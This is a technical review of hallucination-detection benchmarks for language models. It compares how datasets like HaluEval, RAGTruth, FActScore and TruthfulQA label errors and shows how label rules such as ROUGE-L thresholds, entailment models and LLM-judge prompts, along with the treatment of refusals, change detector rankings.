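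TruthfulQA's labels are finer than the true-or-false verdicts that most papers report. Evaluators choose one of 13 descriptions for each answer, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1, and an answer counts as truthful if it scores at least 0.5. "Mostly true" scores 0.9 and "mixed true/false" scores 0.1. A wrong answer still fails if it is hedged. For example, an answer that expresses uncertainty about what percentage of the brain people use, but guesses around 10%, scores 0.2. An answer with no truth value, such as "No" in reply to "Why do veins appear blue?", scores 0.5 and counts as truthful, while a self-contradictory answer scores 0.49 and does not. Refusals score 1, so a detector can improve its results on this dataset by recognizing refusals and giving them low hallucination scores.

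### Eight datasets compared

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind *OpenHalDet*) released two collections. The larger has 30,000 hallucinated answers, dialogue replies and summaries that ChatGPT was instructed to write, each paired with a correct version. The smaller has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to user requests, which people labelled with the help of a search engine. When a paper reports "results on HaluEval", the phrase may refer to either collection, and readers can usually tell which only from the number of items or the task.

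*ANAH* (2024) compares each sentence with a fragment of a reference document. One of its four labels, No Fact, is for sentences with nothing to check. In the annotation prompt for the follow-up, *ANAH-v2* (2024), "unverifiable" means that the reference points neither mention nor support the information, and *ANAH* probably used that label in the same sense.

| Dataset | Evidence allowed | Label classes | True but unsupported content | Unverifiable content | Origin of the errors |
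|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | The passages, article or data in the prompt | Evident or subtle conflict; evident or subtle baseless information | Hallucinated, with an extra tag | Hallucinated, as baseless information | Natural |
| HaluEval | Supplied text for the induced part; web search for the human-labelled part | Hallucinated or not | Hallucinated under one of the three instructions for summaries | Hallucinated | Induced (30,000); natural but preselected (5,000) |
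| TruthfulQA | Reliable public sources | 13 descriptions, scored and cut at 0.5 | Truthful | No class of its own; the score stands for the probability of truth | Models' own answers to questions written to provoke falsehoods |
| FActScore | English Wikipedia | Supported, Not-supported, Irrelevant | Not-supported | Not-supported | Natural |
| ANAH | A reference document | No Hallucination, Contradictory, Unverifiable, No Fact | Unverifiable | A class of its own, counted as hallucination | Natural |
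| FAVA-Bench | World knowledge, with no supplied text | Entity, relation, contradictory, invented, subjective, unverifiable | Not applicable, as there is no source text | A class of its own, counted as an error | Disputed |
| FaithBench | The text being summarized | Questionable, benign, unwanted (intrinsic or extrinsic) | Benign or questionable | No class of its own | Natural |
| TRIVIA+ | The supplied article | Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned, Supplementary | Not Mentioned, so unfaithful | Not Mentioned, so unfaithful | Natural, from preselected questions |

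The label classes for FAVA-Bench and FaithBench follow the descriptions by Belikova and Rykov. They define FaithBench's extrinsic class as additions that are both unsupported and non-factual, so the table puts true additions under "benign" or "questionable".

Accounts differ on where FAVA-Bench's errors came from. Belikova and Rykov say that its makers injected them, while *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* lists it among the datasets with natural outputs and human labels. The same project produced a detector called FAVA, so the disagreement may come from confusing the detector's training data with the benchmark. Anyone who plans to rely on FAVA-Bench should look at some of its records first.

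Only TruthfulQA and perhaps FAVA-Bench define hallucination as something close to factual error. Most of the others count a true statement as a hallucination if a particular text omits it, so a detector's rank on them is weak evidence of how well it finds factual errors.

### Merging several classes into two

AUROC and F1 need two classes, so anyone who uses a dataset with more has to merge some of them. Contradicted claims always count as hallucinated and supported claims as sound, so the definition depends on which of the two classes the labels in between are merged into.

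TRIVIA+ merges Not Mentioned and Contradicted into "unfaithful", and Supplementary and Supported into "faithful". If Not Mentioned counted as faithful instead, the same annotations would define hallucination as contradiction of the article. Merging makes an even bigger difference in RAGTruth, where baseless information is much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. Counting only conflicts as hallucinations would leave far fewer hallucinations in the test and might change which detector ranks first.

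FActScore uses a single label, Not-supported, for facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it leaves out, so users of the dataset can't choose to count only one kind. Its annotators split biographies into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 Not-supported facts from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before answering. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In seven others, they found no such sentence but thought that Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. One of these was the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. Min and colleagues call these seven cases "page-level contradiction", but they are inferring that a fact is false because Wikipedia doesn't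 mention it. That inference is reasonable for the cast of a well-known film and much less so for a minor actor's gifts to charity, another of their examples.

The third label, Irrelevant, is for facts that have nothing to do with the request or that depend on an earlier mistake. These facts lower a system's score exactly as unsupported ones do, as the figures for PerplexityAI show. Of the total, 64.9% was supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, and the system abstained for the remaining 9.3%. Its published score of 71.5% is 64.9 divided by the 90.7% that wasn't abstention, so the denominator includes irrelevant facts. Without them, PerplexityAI would score about 85% and its lead over ChatGPT would grow from 13 points to about 21.

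Unverifiable text counts as hallucinated in both versions of ANAH and in the human-labelled part of HaluEval, where annotators answered "yes" if a reply was unverifiable, non-factual or irrelevant. It is less clear how to count ANAH's No Fact label. A sentence like "I hope this helps" can't be a factual error, so it probably belongs with the sound sentences. However, it is safer to drop such sentences, because almost any detector would mark them as sound and including them makes the task easier.

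FaithBench's "benign" class is the hardest to place. Belikova and Rykov list it as a kind of hallucination, so a reader who cares about strict faithfulness would count it as hallucinated, but someone who wants to block only harmful output would not. Two papers could therefore use the same annotations and rank different detectors first. The "questionable" class has the same problem, and leaving it out would make the test easier by removing the borderline cases.

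### From sentences to a whole response

Many datasets label spans, sentences or claims, but a system that decides whether to show an answer needs one label for the whole response. TRIVIA+ uses the strictest label found in any sentence, in the order Contradicted, Not Mentioned, Supported. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* gives an example with three sentences about the Battle of Gettysburg, checked against a short passage:

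1. The battle lasted from July 1 to July 3, 1863: Supported.
2. It took place near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, with over 50,000 casualties: Not Mentioned, because the passage gives no number.
3. It is widely seen as the turning point of the Civil War: Supported.

The strictest label given to any of the three sentences is Not Mentioned, so the whole response counts as unfaithful. Under a majority rule it would count as faithful, because two of the three sentences are supported. The one unsupported detail, the number of casualties, is close to historians' usual estimates, so the response would probably also pass a test for factual error.

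This choice can reverse a ranking even if every sentence label stays the same. Suppose two detectors give each sentence the same score, but one reports the highest score in the response and the other reports the average. The following invented responses have ten sentences each.

| Response | Highest score | Average score | Strictest-label rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsupported sentence, scored 0.9; nine supported, scored 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | hallucinated | sound |
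| Six unsupported sentences, scored 0.6; four supported, scored 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Ten supported sentences, scored 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | sound | sound |

Both detectors use the same information. Under the strictest-label rule, the detector that takes the highest score has an AUROC of 1 and the one that averages the scores has an AUROC of 0.5. Under the majority rule, the two values swap.

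The strict rule also makes long responses more likely to count as hallucinated. If each sentence had a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the rest, 14% of three-sentence responses and 40% of ten-sentence responses would contain at least one unsupported sentence. Under the majority rule, almost no ten-sentence response would count as hallucinated. Real errors aren't independent, but Niu and colleagues found more hallucinated spans in longer responses. The strict rule will therefore overstate the performance of a detector whose scores rise with length, so it's worth checking how well length alone predicts the labels.

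Min and colleagues object that the strictest rule treats very different texts alike. In their example, a biography with two thirds of its facts right and one with only a tenth right would both score zero. They prefer to report the share of supported facts. That works well for comparing generators, but someone who must either show or withhold an answer needs a yes-or-no label. If a single wrong dose in a medical answer could hurt someone, the strict rule is the right one, despite its bias towards flagging long texts.

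Even a sentence label may combine judgments about several facts. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so labeling a single sentence can already require a rule for combining facts. Later users of a dataset may also change the unit. RAGTruth has word-level labels, but *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) computes all its metrics for whole answers. A ranking on "RAGTruth" could therefore be based on words or whole answers.

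### Natural and induced errors

Natural errors are expensive to collect, particularly from good generators. Annotators found hallucinations in only 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. At that rate, collecting 100 hallucinated answers requires annotating about 2,000. Asking a model for wrong answers is much cheaper, and it lets the dataset's designer decide what kinds of error to include and how many of each.

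Li, Cheng and colleagues did this for the larger part of HaluEval. For question answering, they gave ChatGPT a question, some background text and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible but incorrect answer in one of four ways, such as contradicting the text or misunderstanding the question. They used different prompting styles to get two candidates for each question, and ChatGPT picked the more convincing one. Nobody checked the 30,000 results by hand. An answer counts as hallucinated because ChatGPT was told to hallucinate when writing it.

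That works only if the instructions produce the intended errors, and two details of HaluEval raise doubts. About half of the question-answering items come from the instruction to be too general or too specific. Such an answer can be true, though the prompt also requires it to be wrong. The prompt for summaries has a similar conflict, since it requires a factually incorrect summary but lists, as one method, writing a summary that is factual but goes beyond the document. In its example, a story about an abandoned chameleon, the "hallucinated" summary has the animal found in a Cardiff park, and the document as printed doesn't mention Cardiff. But the "right" summary places the animal in Cardiff Bay, so under strict faithfulness it is hallucinated too.

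Induced errors can also leave traces unrelated to truth or support. In HaluEval, the right answers come from an older dataset and the wrong ones from ChatGPT, so a detector can learn to recognize ChatGPT's style. The prompt also allows the wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is as short as "U.S. Highway 60". The filtering step probably doesn't remove these traces, because it selects answers one at a time for how plausible they look to ChatGPT. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can pick up patterns that no reader would notice.

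The results in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* fit this explanation. A Mistral-7B model trained on each dataset in turn had an AUROC of 0.999 on HaluEval's question-answering part, 0.871 on RAGTruth's and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. An LLM judge without such training scored 0.815, 0.825 and 0.766. The judge did no better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, though it should have if HaluEval's errors were simply more blatant. Of the two, only the trained model, which could learn how the dataset was made, did better on HaluEval. Traces may not fully explain the difference, since SelfCheckGPT, which has no training either, also did much better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. A likely reason is that HaluEval's answers are only a few words long, so a fresh sample either matches or plainly contradicts them.

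Natural outputs can have a milder version of this problem when the designers choose which ones to keep. Belikova and Rykov call genuine model errors "semi-natural" when they arise under conditions arranged to produce them. TruthfulQA fits that description because its questions invite common misconceptions. While writing the first 437 of its 817 questions, Lin and colleagues also discarded any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The focus on misconceptions puts sampling methods at a disadvantage because they miss errors that a model repeats every time.

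For the human-labelled part of HaluEval, Li, Cheng and colleagues sampled three replies to each request and kept the 5,000 requests whose replies were least similar. Because the replies to nearly all of these requests are inconsistent, a sampling method such as SelfCheckGPT probably separates hallucinated replies from sound ones less well. TRIVIA+ includes only questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, which raised the share of hallucinated responses to 35%. Its designers compared detectors at two levels of word overlap and found AUROC differences of about 0.05 at most, so this filter seems fairly harmless.

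A simple check for traces is to train a small classifier on the answers alone, or even just on their length. Such a classifier has no access to the source, so it can't check whether the source supports an answer. If it still separates the two classes well, a trained detector's high score on the same dataset may also come from these traces. An untrained judge's score is less suspect, because the judge wasn't trained on the differences in style between the two classes.

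## Checking the automatic labels behind a ranking

Many detector rankings come from tests in which a program, not a person, labels the model's answers. Researchers have a model answer questions from a dataset such as TriviaQA, which includes a short reference answer for each question. The program then labels each answer by comparing it with the reference. The detectors usually are not given the reference, so it affects the test only through the labels. If the program wrongly labels long answers as incorrect, detectors that flag long answers will rank higher.

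### From a short reference to a label

Many papers label answers by counting the words they share with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the usual version of the score is $2L/(m+n)$. Answers that score below a fixed threshold are labeled as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues found thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 in papers that propose detectors. These thresholds are harsh when the reference is short. A correct answer that contains a one-word reference scores $2/(n+1)$, so it falls below 0.3 if it has six or more words and below 0.5 if it has four or more.

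*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors in both directions. The correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 against the reference "1813" and counts as hallucinated. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes the threshold of 0.3.

An entailment model can also supply the label by checking whether the reference entails the answer. The third common choice is an LLM judge, which applies the definition in its prompt, or guesses at one if the prompt is vague. One question Valjakka and colleagues used is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The table shows how five label rules should treat some invented answers to this question.

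| Answer | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | Entailment model | Judge: the reference must support every claim | Judge: the main answer must match | Judge: no claim may be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | sound | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| The Yarra flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria | hallucinated (0.14) | hallucinated | hallucinated | sound | sound |
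| Melbourne, founded in 1935 | sound (0.40) | hallucinated | hallucinated | sound | hallucinated |
| Sydney | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| I'm not sure | hallucinated | hallucinated | sound | depends on the rule for refusals | sound |

Melbourne was founded in 1835, so the third answer contains a false detail. ROUGE-L labels it correct and labels the longer answer incorrect, although the longer answer is entirely true. No two of the five rules label all five answers the same way.

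### Automatic labels against human ones

To measure how far such rules depart from human judgement, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA and had three small open models answer each. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting Wikipedia and other public sources where the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.808.

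Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or fails to support, and forbids outside knowledge. The correctness prompt states that a detail missing from the reference is not thereby contradicted, and it counts only contradictions and false specific details. The two prompts roughly put $y_{\text{faith}}$ and $y_{\text{fact}}$ into words. These are the results for the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, where a false alarm is an answer that the judge flagged and the annotator called sound:

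| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
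| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had called sound. A detector test using those labels would compare 297 "hallucinated" answers with three sound ones, so every AUROC would depend on how the detector scored those three. The correctness prompt raised the kappa from 0.021 to 0.619 on the same answers.

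GPT-5.4's false alarms don't make it a bad judge, because it was told to flag anything the reference doesn't support, and most of Mistral's answers say more than a reference of a few words can support. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so the false alarms are errors only if the labels are meant to measure factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed well with the annotator under both prompts, which suggests that it accepted true additions even when told not to. GPT-5.4 might be the better choice for a researcher who wants strict faithfulness to the reference.

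Llama-3-8B erred in the opposite direction, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers under the correctness prompt. That prompt supplies no sources beyond the reference, so the judge can check an added date or name only against facts stored in the model. A small model often lacks those facts, which probably explains some of the misses.

The correctness prompt was also longer, with numbered rules and a decision tree, so its format might have caused the improvement. To separate the effect of format from that of the definition, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

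| Definition in the prompt | Short prompt | Prompt with rules and decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the reference | kappa 0.409, 266 false alarms | kappa 0.305, 317 false alarms |
| Factual correctness | kappa 0.714, 60 false alarms | kappa 0.739, 56 false alarms |

Changing the definition from faithfulness to correctness raised kappa with the human labels by 0.305 in the short format and by 0.434 in the structured one. Adding structure barely changed agreement for the correctness prompt but lowered it for the faithfulness prompt, presumably because the judge applied the unwanted definition more strictly. Adding rules for borderline cases to the correctness prompt brought no consistent gain.

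The entailment model's errors were almost all false alarms. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinated and missed only six of the 401 hallucinated ones. Its kappa never rose above 0.053 at that threshold, and even the best threshold in hindsight, 0.01, raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40. One cause is that some answers add true information that isn't in the reference. Another is probably that the model compares the answer with the reference alone, without the question, so a correct answer can fail just because it is a full sentence. For example, the reference "Melbourne" doesn't entail that the Yarra flows through Melbourne, because it doesn't mention the river.

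Valjakka and colleagues tested the effect of additions directly. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had called sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol shorten each one to the part that answers the question, deleting words but changing none. People checked the cuts and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, under the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the original answers and 32 of the shortened ones. The label changed from hallucinated to sound for 45 answers and from sound to hallucinated for four. Extra material therefore accounts for more than half of the false alarms in this set. The cuts also removed caveats and remarks such as "as a helpful AI", so true facts missing from the reference don't explain the whole effect.

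Even with a good prompt, judges make more errors on long or truncated answers. The three best judges under the correctness prompt disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They did slightly worse on the 258 answers that were cut off by a length limit. The two humans also agreed with each other less often on those truncated answers, though the drop was smaller.

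This study compares labels with each other and does not rank detectors. It shows that a careless prompt can add many false alarms to a test set, but not whether those errors would change which detector ranks first.

### The same detectors under two label rules

Janiak and colleagues ranked detectors on answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without supporting passages. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The answers and the detector scores stayed the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the labels.

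They compared six detectors. Perplexity and semantic entropy work as described earlier, and length-normalized entropy estimates uncertainty from the probabilities of several sampled answers. EigenScore measures how consistent the generator's hidden states are across samples. LogDet and eRank measure how widely the hidden states of a single answer spread out. For Llama on NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, the results were:

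| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | Rank | AUROC, judge labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.825 | 1 | 0.632 | 4 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 2 | 0.686 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 3 | 0.742 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 4 | 0.700 | 2 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.521 | 5 | 0.605 | 5 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 6 | 0.515 | 6 |

The rank differences are 3, 1, 2, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 18. Spearman's rho is therefore $1-6\cdot 18/(6\cdot 35)$, or about 0.49. Most of that agreement comes from the two weakest detectors, which keep their places, while all of the top four change rank.

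Two generators and three datasets give six combinations, and the top detector depends on the choice of labels in five of them. Under the judge's labels, semantic entropy ranks first in all six. Under ROUGE-L labels, eRank ranks first in four, EigenScore in one and semantic entropy in one.

Answer length explains much of this. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers, and eRank tends to rise with length because it can't exceed the number of tokens in the answer. For the two generators, the correlation with answer length was 0.76 and 0.80 for eRank, 0.83 and 0.89 for EigenScore, and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues also tested answer length alone as a detector. For Llama on NQ-Open, it ranked first of nine under ROUGE-L, ahead of eRank, but seventh under the judge. They had adapted eRank for hallucination detection themselves and now present it as an example of how ROUGE can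 mislead detector developers.

Their headline figure, an AUROC drop of up to 45.9%, comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the fall by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is normal for a percentage fall, gives about 31%. Neither percentage is very informative for AUROC, because guessing scores 0.5. Measured from there, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

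The evidence that the judge is closer to the truth comes from 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, each labelled by three people. Janiak and colleagues chose this sample to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. They report a precision of 0.401 for ROUGE-L and 0.736 for the judge, with the same recall of 0.957 for both, and agreement with the human labels of 0.142 and 0.723. The following counts reproduce all of those figures, if "agreement" means Cohen's kappa:

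| | Flagged | Of these, hallucinated according to people | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 100 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 91 | 67 | 24 | 3 |

On these counts, ROUGE-L flagged far too many answers and missed very few hallucinations. This matches the abstract of *The Illusion of Progress*, which describes ROUGE's precision as "extremely low". But the paper's section on the human study describes the precision as high and claims that ROUGE misses many hallucinations, which contradicts the table beside it. An appendix describes the sample as consisting of answers on which the two label rules disagree, but given the counts, they can disagree on at most 130 of the 200 answers. The judge is clearly better than ROUGE on this sample, with a kappa of 0.723 compared with 0.142. Both values are poor estimates for ordinary answers, because a sample rich in disagreements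 overstates how often the two rules differ.

ROUGE-L can also err in the other direction, by missing hallucinations. When Valjakka and colleagues tuned its threshold to match their human labels, the best values were between 0.03 and 0.07, and at those values most of its errors were misses. On Mistral's answers, it gave six false alarms and missed 83 hallucinations. A reader who knows only that a paper used ROUGE-L can't tell whether the labels mark too many answers as hallucinations or too few.

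A more basic objection to treating the judge's ranking as correct is that the judge also compares answers with a reference. Its prompt contains the question, the dataset's reference answer under the name "Ground Truth", and the model's answer. One example in the prompt accepts a full sentence about Robert Downey Jr. playing Tony Stark when the reference contains only the actor's name. The judge should therefore accept true additions, which is an improvement on ROUGE-L. But the prompt has no instruction to check additions, so the judge would probably also accept "Melbourne, founded in 1935", despite the false date. It will probably reject a true answer if the reference is wrong. The experiment shows that the ranking changes when the label rule goes from shared words to a matching main answer, but not whether semantic entropy would still lead if one false detail were enough to make an answer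 count as wrong.

The disagreement between the rules also depends on how the generator answers. When Janiak and colleagues added five examples of short answers to Llama's prompt, its answers looked more like the references. Perplexity then came first on NQ-Open under both label rules, and rho rose to 0.83. Semantic entropy was only fourth under the judge. A crude label rule can therefore be good enough for a test with short answers, even if it would make a test with wordy answers unreliable.

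Two other groups found the same kind of instability. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) applied seven label rules to eight detectors and found that the ranking changed with the rule. Baselines that measure only length did well under most of the rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under LLM judges. On 450 answers, each labelled by four people, the LLM judges agreed best with the human labels. The next best rule takes little compute. It accepts an answer of any length that contains all the words of the reference in order, but a model can pass by listing several possible answers.

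Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the label rule that most favours a particular detector. With an average over several judges as the reference, a detector based on the least probable token in the answer finished in the top three in 12.5% of cases. With the most favourable rule, it did so in 50%. Perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44%. A researcher can get the same result unintentionally by trying several label rules and keeping the one under which the new method "works".

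### Refusals

An answer such as "I don't have enough information" makes no claim about the world that could be false, and label rules treat such refusals in three ways. Janiak and colleagues have the judge mark refusals separately and then count them as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues count "I am not sure" as sound, and the standard scoring of TruthfulQA does much the same. Li and colleagues leave refusals out of the test, along with answers that the judge gave an invalid label.

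The choice matters little when refusals are rare, but the prompt alone can make them common. Llama refused 139 of the NQ-Open questions when it had no examples and 692 when it had five. In the second case, refusals made up about 27% of the answers that counted as hallucinated under the judge's labels. If $r$ is that share, the AUROC of a detector splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-r)\,A_{\text{wrong}}+r\,A_{\text{refusal}}$$

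Here $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one, and $A_{\text{refusal}}$ is the chance that a refusal does. Suppose a detector has an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 0.80 and $r$ is 0.27. Its AUROC is 0.85 if it scores every refusal above every correct answer and 0.58 if it scores every refusal below them, even though it tells wrong answers from correct ones equally well in both cases. A sampling method could fall at the lower end, because it gives consistent responses low scores, and a generator that declines the same question ten times is consistent.

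Counting refusals as hallucinated makes sense if the score is used to decide when to send a question to a person, since a person should handle refused questions as well as wrongly answered ones, but not if hallucination is defined as factual error. Leaving refusals out gives the cleanest comparison on the remaining answers, but it doesn't show how the detector will treat refusals in use. It also requires a rule for hedged guesses.

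### A failed labeller for TruthfulQA

A bad label rule can also hide the differences between detectors. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two compressed 3-billion-parameter models. On TriviaQA, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, although the order of the detectors differed between the models. On TruthfulQA, the paper labelled each answer by its word overlap with the dataset's multiple-choice options, and the same detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. Seven of the eight confidence intervals included 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

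Mittal and Mittal blame the labels. Word overlap is certainly a poor guide to correctness on this dataset, because a truth and a misconception often use nearly the same words. "People use 10% of their brains" and "People use 100% of their brains" differ in one word out of six. Mittal and Mittal also point out that the labels imply accuracies of 62.0% and 59.5%, when models of this size should score below 30%. They conclude that the labeller marks about half of the wrong answers as correct.

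That last argument is weak because the 30% figure comes from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, which predates both models, and the figure refers to multiple-choice questions rather than free answers. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, human annotators judged 69% of free answers to TruthfulQA questions from models two to three times the size to be sound. An accuracy of about 60% is therefore not implausible in itself.

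The same check raises more serious doubts about their TriviaQA labels. Those labels, based on exact matches with some allowance for shared words, imply accuracies of 6.0% and 2.5%. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* labeled 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers correct. A smaller, compressed model would do worse, but hardly by that much, so the exact-match labels probably reject many correct answers written as full sentences. The high AUROC values on TriviaQA therefore don't prove that the detectors were working and that only the TruthfulQA labels were at fault.

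TruthfulQA's repeated misconceptions could also have made the sampling methods fail, regardless of how the answers were labeled. Labeling the same answers again by another rule would separate the two explanations, which call for different remedies. Mittal and Mittal plan to do this but haven't yet. Until then, the near-chance scores are good evidence that something in the test was broken, but weaker evidence about which part.

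### Validating a label rule

Someone who builds a test can check its labels before running any detectors. A reader of a published ranking can do the first two steps using the prompt in the paper, and can do the rest if the researchers have released their outputs and labels.

1. Write the rule down, including how it treats refusals and the borderline cases that came up in choosing a definition. "Correct according to the ground truth" settles none of these.
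2. Try it on a handful of constructed answers. Valjakka and colleagues used six kinds: an exact match, a correct answer with a true addition, a correct answer with a false one, a wrong answer with an invented detail, a plain mismatch, and a refusal. A rule that fails here is unusable. Passing proves little, since all seven judges passed, including Llama-3-8B, which then missed most of the hallucinations in Mistral's real answers.
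3. Have people label a random sample of real outputs from every generator in the test. They need to apply the definition from step 1 without seeing the automatic labels or the detector scores. If the sample deliberately includes extra conflicts between two rules, the results need reweighting before they say anything about the whole test. A sample of 200 answers is enough to expose a badly wrong rule but not to measure a good one precisely. With ten false alarms among 100 sound answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%.
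4. Count false alarms and misses separately, and break both down by generator and answer length. Two rules can have the same kappa and opposite errors. Any threshold should come from answers that play no part in this check.
5. Enter answer length as a detector. If it does much better under the automatic labels than under the human ones, the rule is confusing length with error, and every detector that correlates with length is getting undeserved credit.
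6. Keep the judge out of the competition. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model supplies the labels and forms part of a detector, the two are likely to share mistakes, which would count as successes for that detector.
7. Repeat the ranking with other judges and other wordings of the same definition. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute each detector's score separately under every judge and average the results, and they found that four judges roughly halve the variation that comes from relying on one. The average doesn't help if every prompt contains the wrong definition, because the judges will then tend to make the same false alarms. If the leading detector changes from one judge to the next, the test hasn't identified a winner, and the human-labelled sample is a better place to compare the candidates than another round of automatic labels.

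## Reading disagreement among human annotators

Two people who read the same output under the same instructions often label it differently, for one of three reasons. One of them may have missed an error, which a second look usually resolves. The instructions may not cover the case, so each person makes up a rule for it, and clarifying the instructions and relabelling resolves the disagreement. Or the text may have two reasonable readings, only one of which the source supports, and neither a second look nor clearer instructions will remove that ambiguity.

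Even specialists miss errors. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 people, most of them experts in hallucination detection, label 660 summaries. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose sharply after they discussed their differences, although they were free to keep their original labels.

The annotation instructions had gaps in SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 contest on finding hallucinated stretches of text in image descriptions. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a paper by one competing team, reports that 80–86% of the marked characters were marked by only one of three annotators. The contest defined hallucination as text that the image contradicts or does not support. This definition does not settle whether a place name is hallucinated when a model correctly works out where a photograph was taken but nothing in the picture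 names the place. Some annotators marked such names as hallucinated.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of real ambiguity in a summary stating that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but gives no year for the move. The sentence is supported if "in 2007" refers to the protests and unsupported if it refers to the move.

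### What agreement figures measure

Published agreement figures differ widely, largely because the annotators did different tasks. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two people compared answers with verified ones, and a wrong answer that expressed doubt did not count as a hallucination. For *HalluVerse25* (2025) and *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators saw a text beside a version edited to contain an error, which showed them where to look. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports agreement separately for obvious and less obvious claims about company finances. The table gives Cohen's kappa, except that FaithBench uses Krippendorff's alpha (a similar measure for any number of annotators) and TRIVIA+ reports accuracy.

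| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Compare answers with verified ones; hedged errors exempt | 0.94–0.98 |
| *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* | Check stated sums of money | 0.88 |
| | Check less obvious but explicit claims | 0.66 |
| | Check implied claims | 0.45 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Judge short answers for factual error, with outside sources | 0.81 (interval 0.73–0.88) |
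| *Halluverse-M^3* | Compare original and edited texts in four languages | 0.74–0.83 |
| *HalluVerse25* | Compare original and edited sentences in three languages | 0.72–0.81 |
| Bao and colleagues | Tell consistent from unwanted content in hard summaries | 0.75 |
| | The same, with "benign" counted as consistent | 0.68 |
| | The same, with "questionable" as a third class | 0.58 |
| *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* | Label sentences against long articles (TRIVIA+) | 77% accurate alone; 89% where two agreed |

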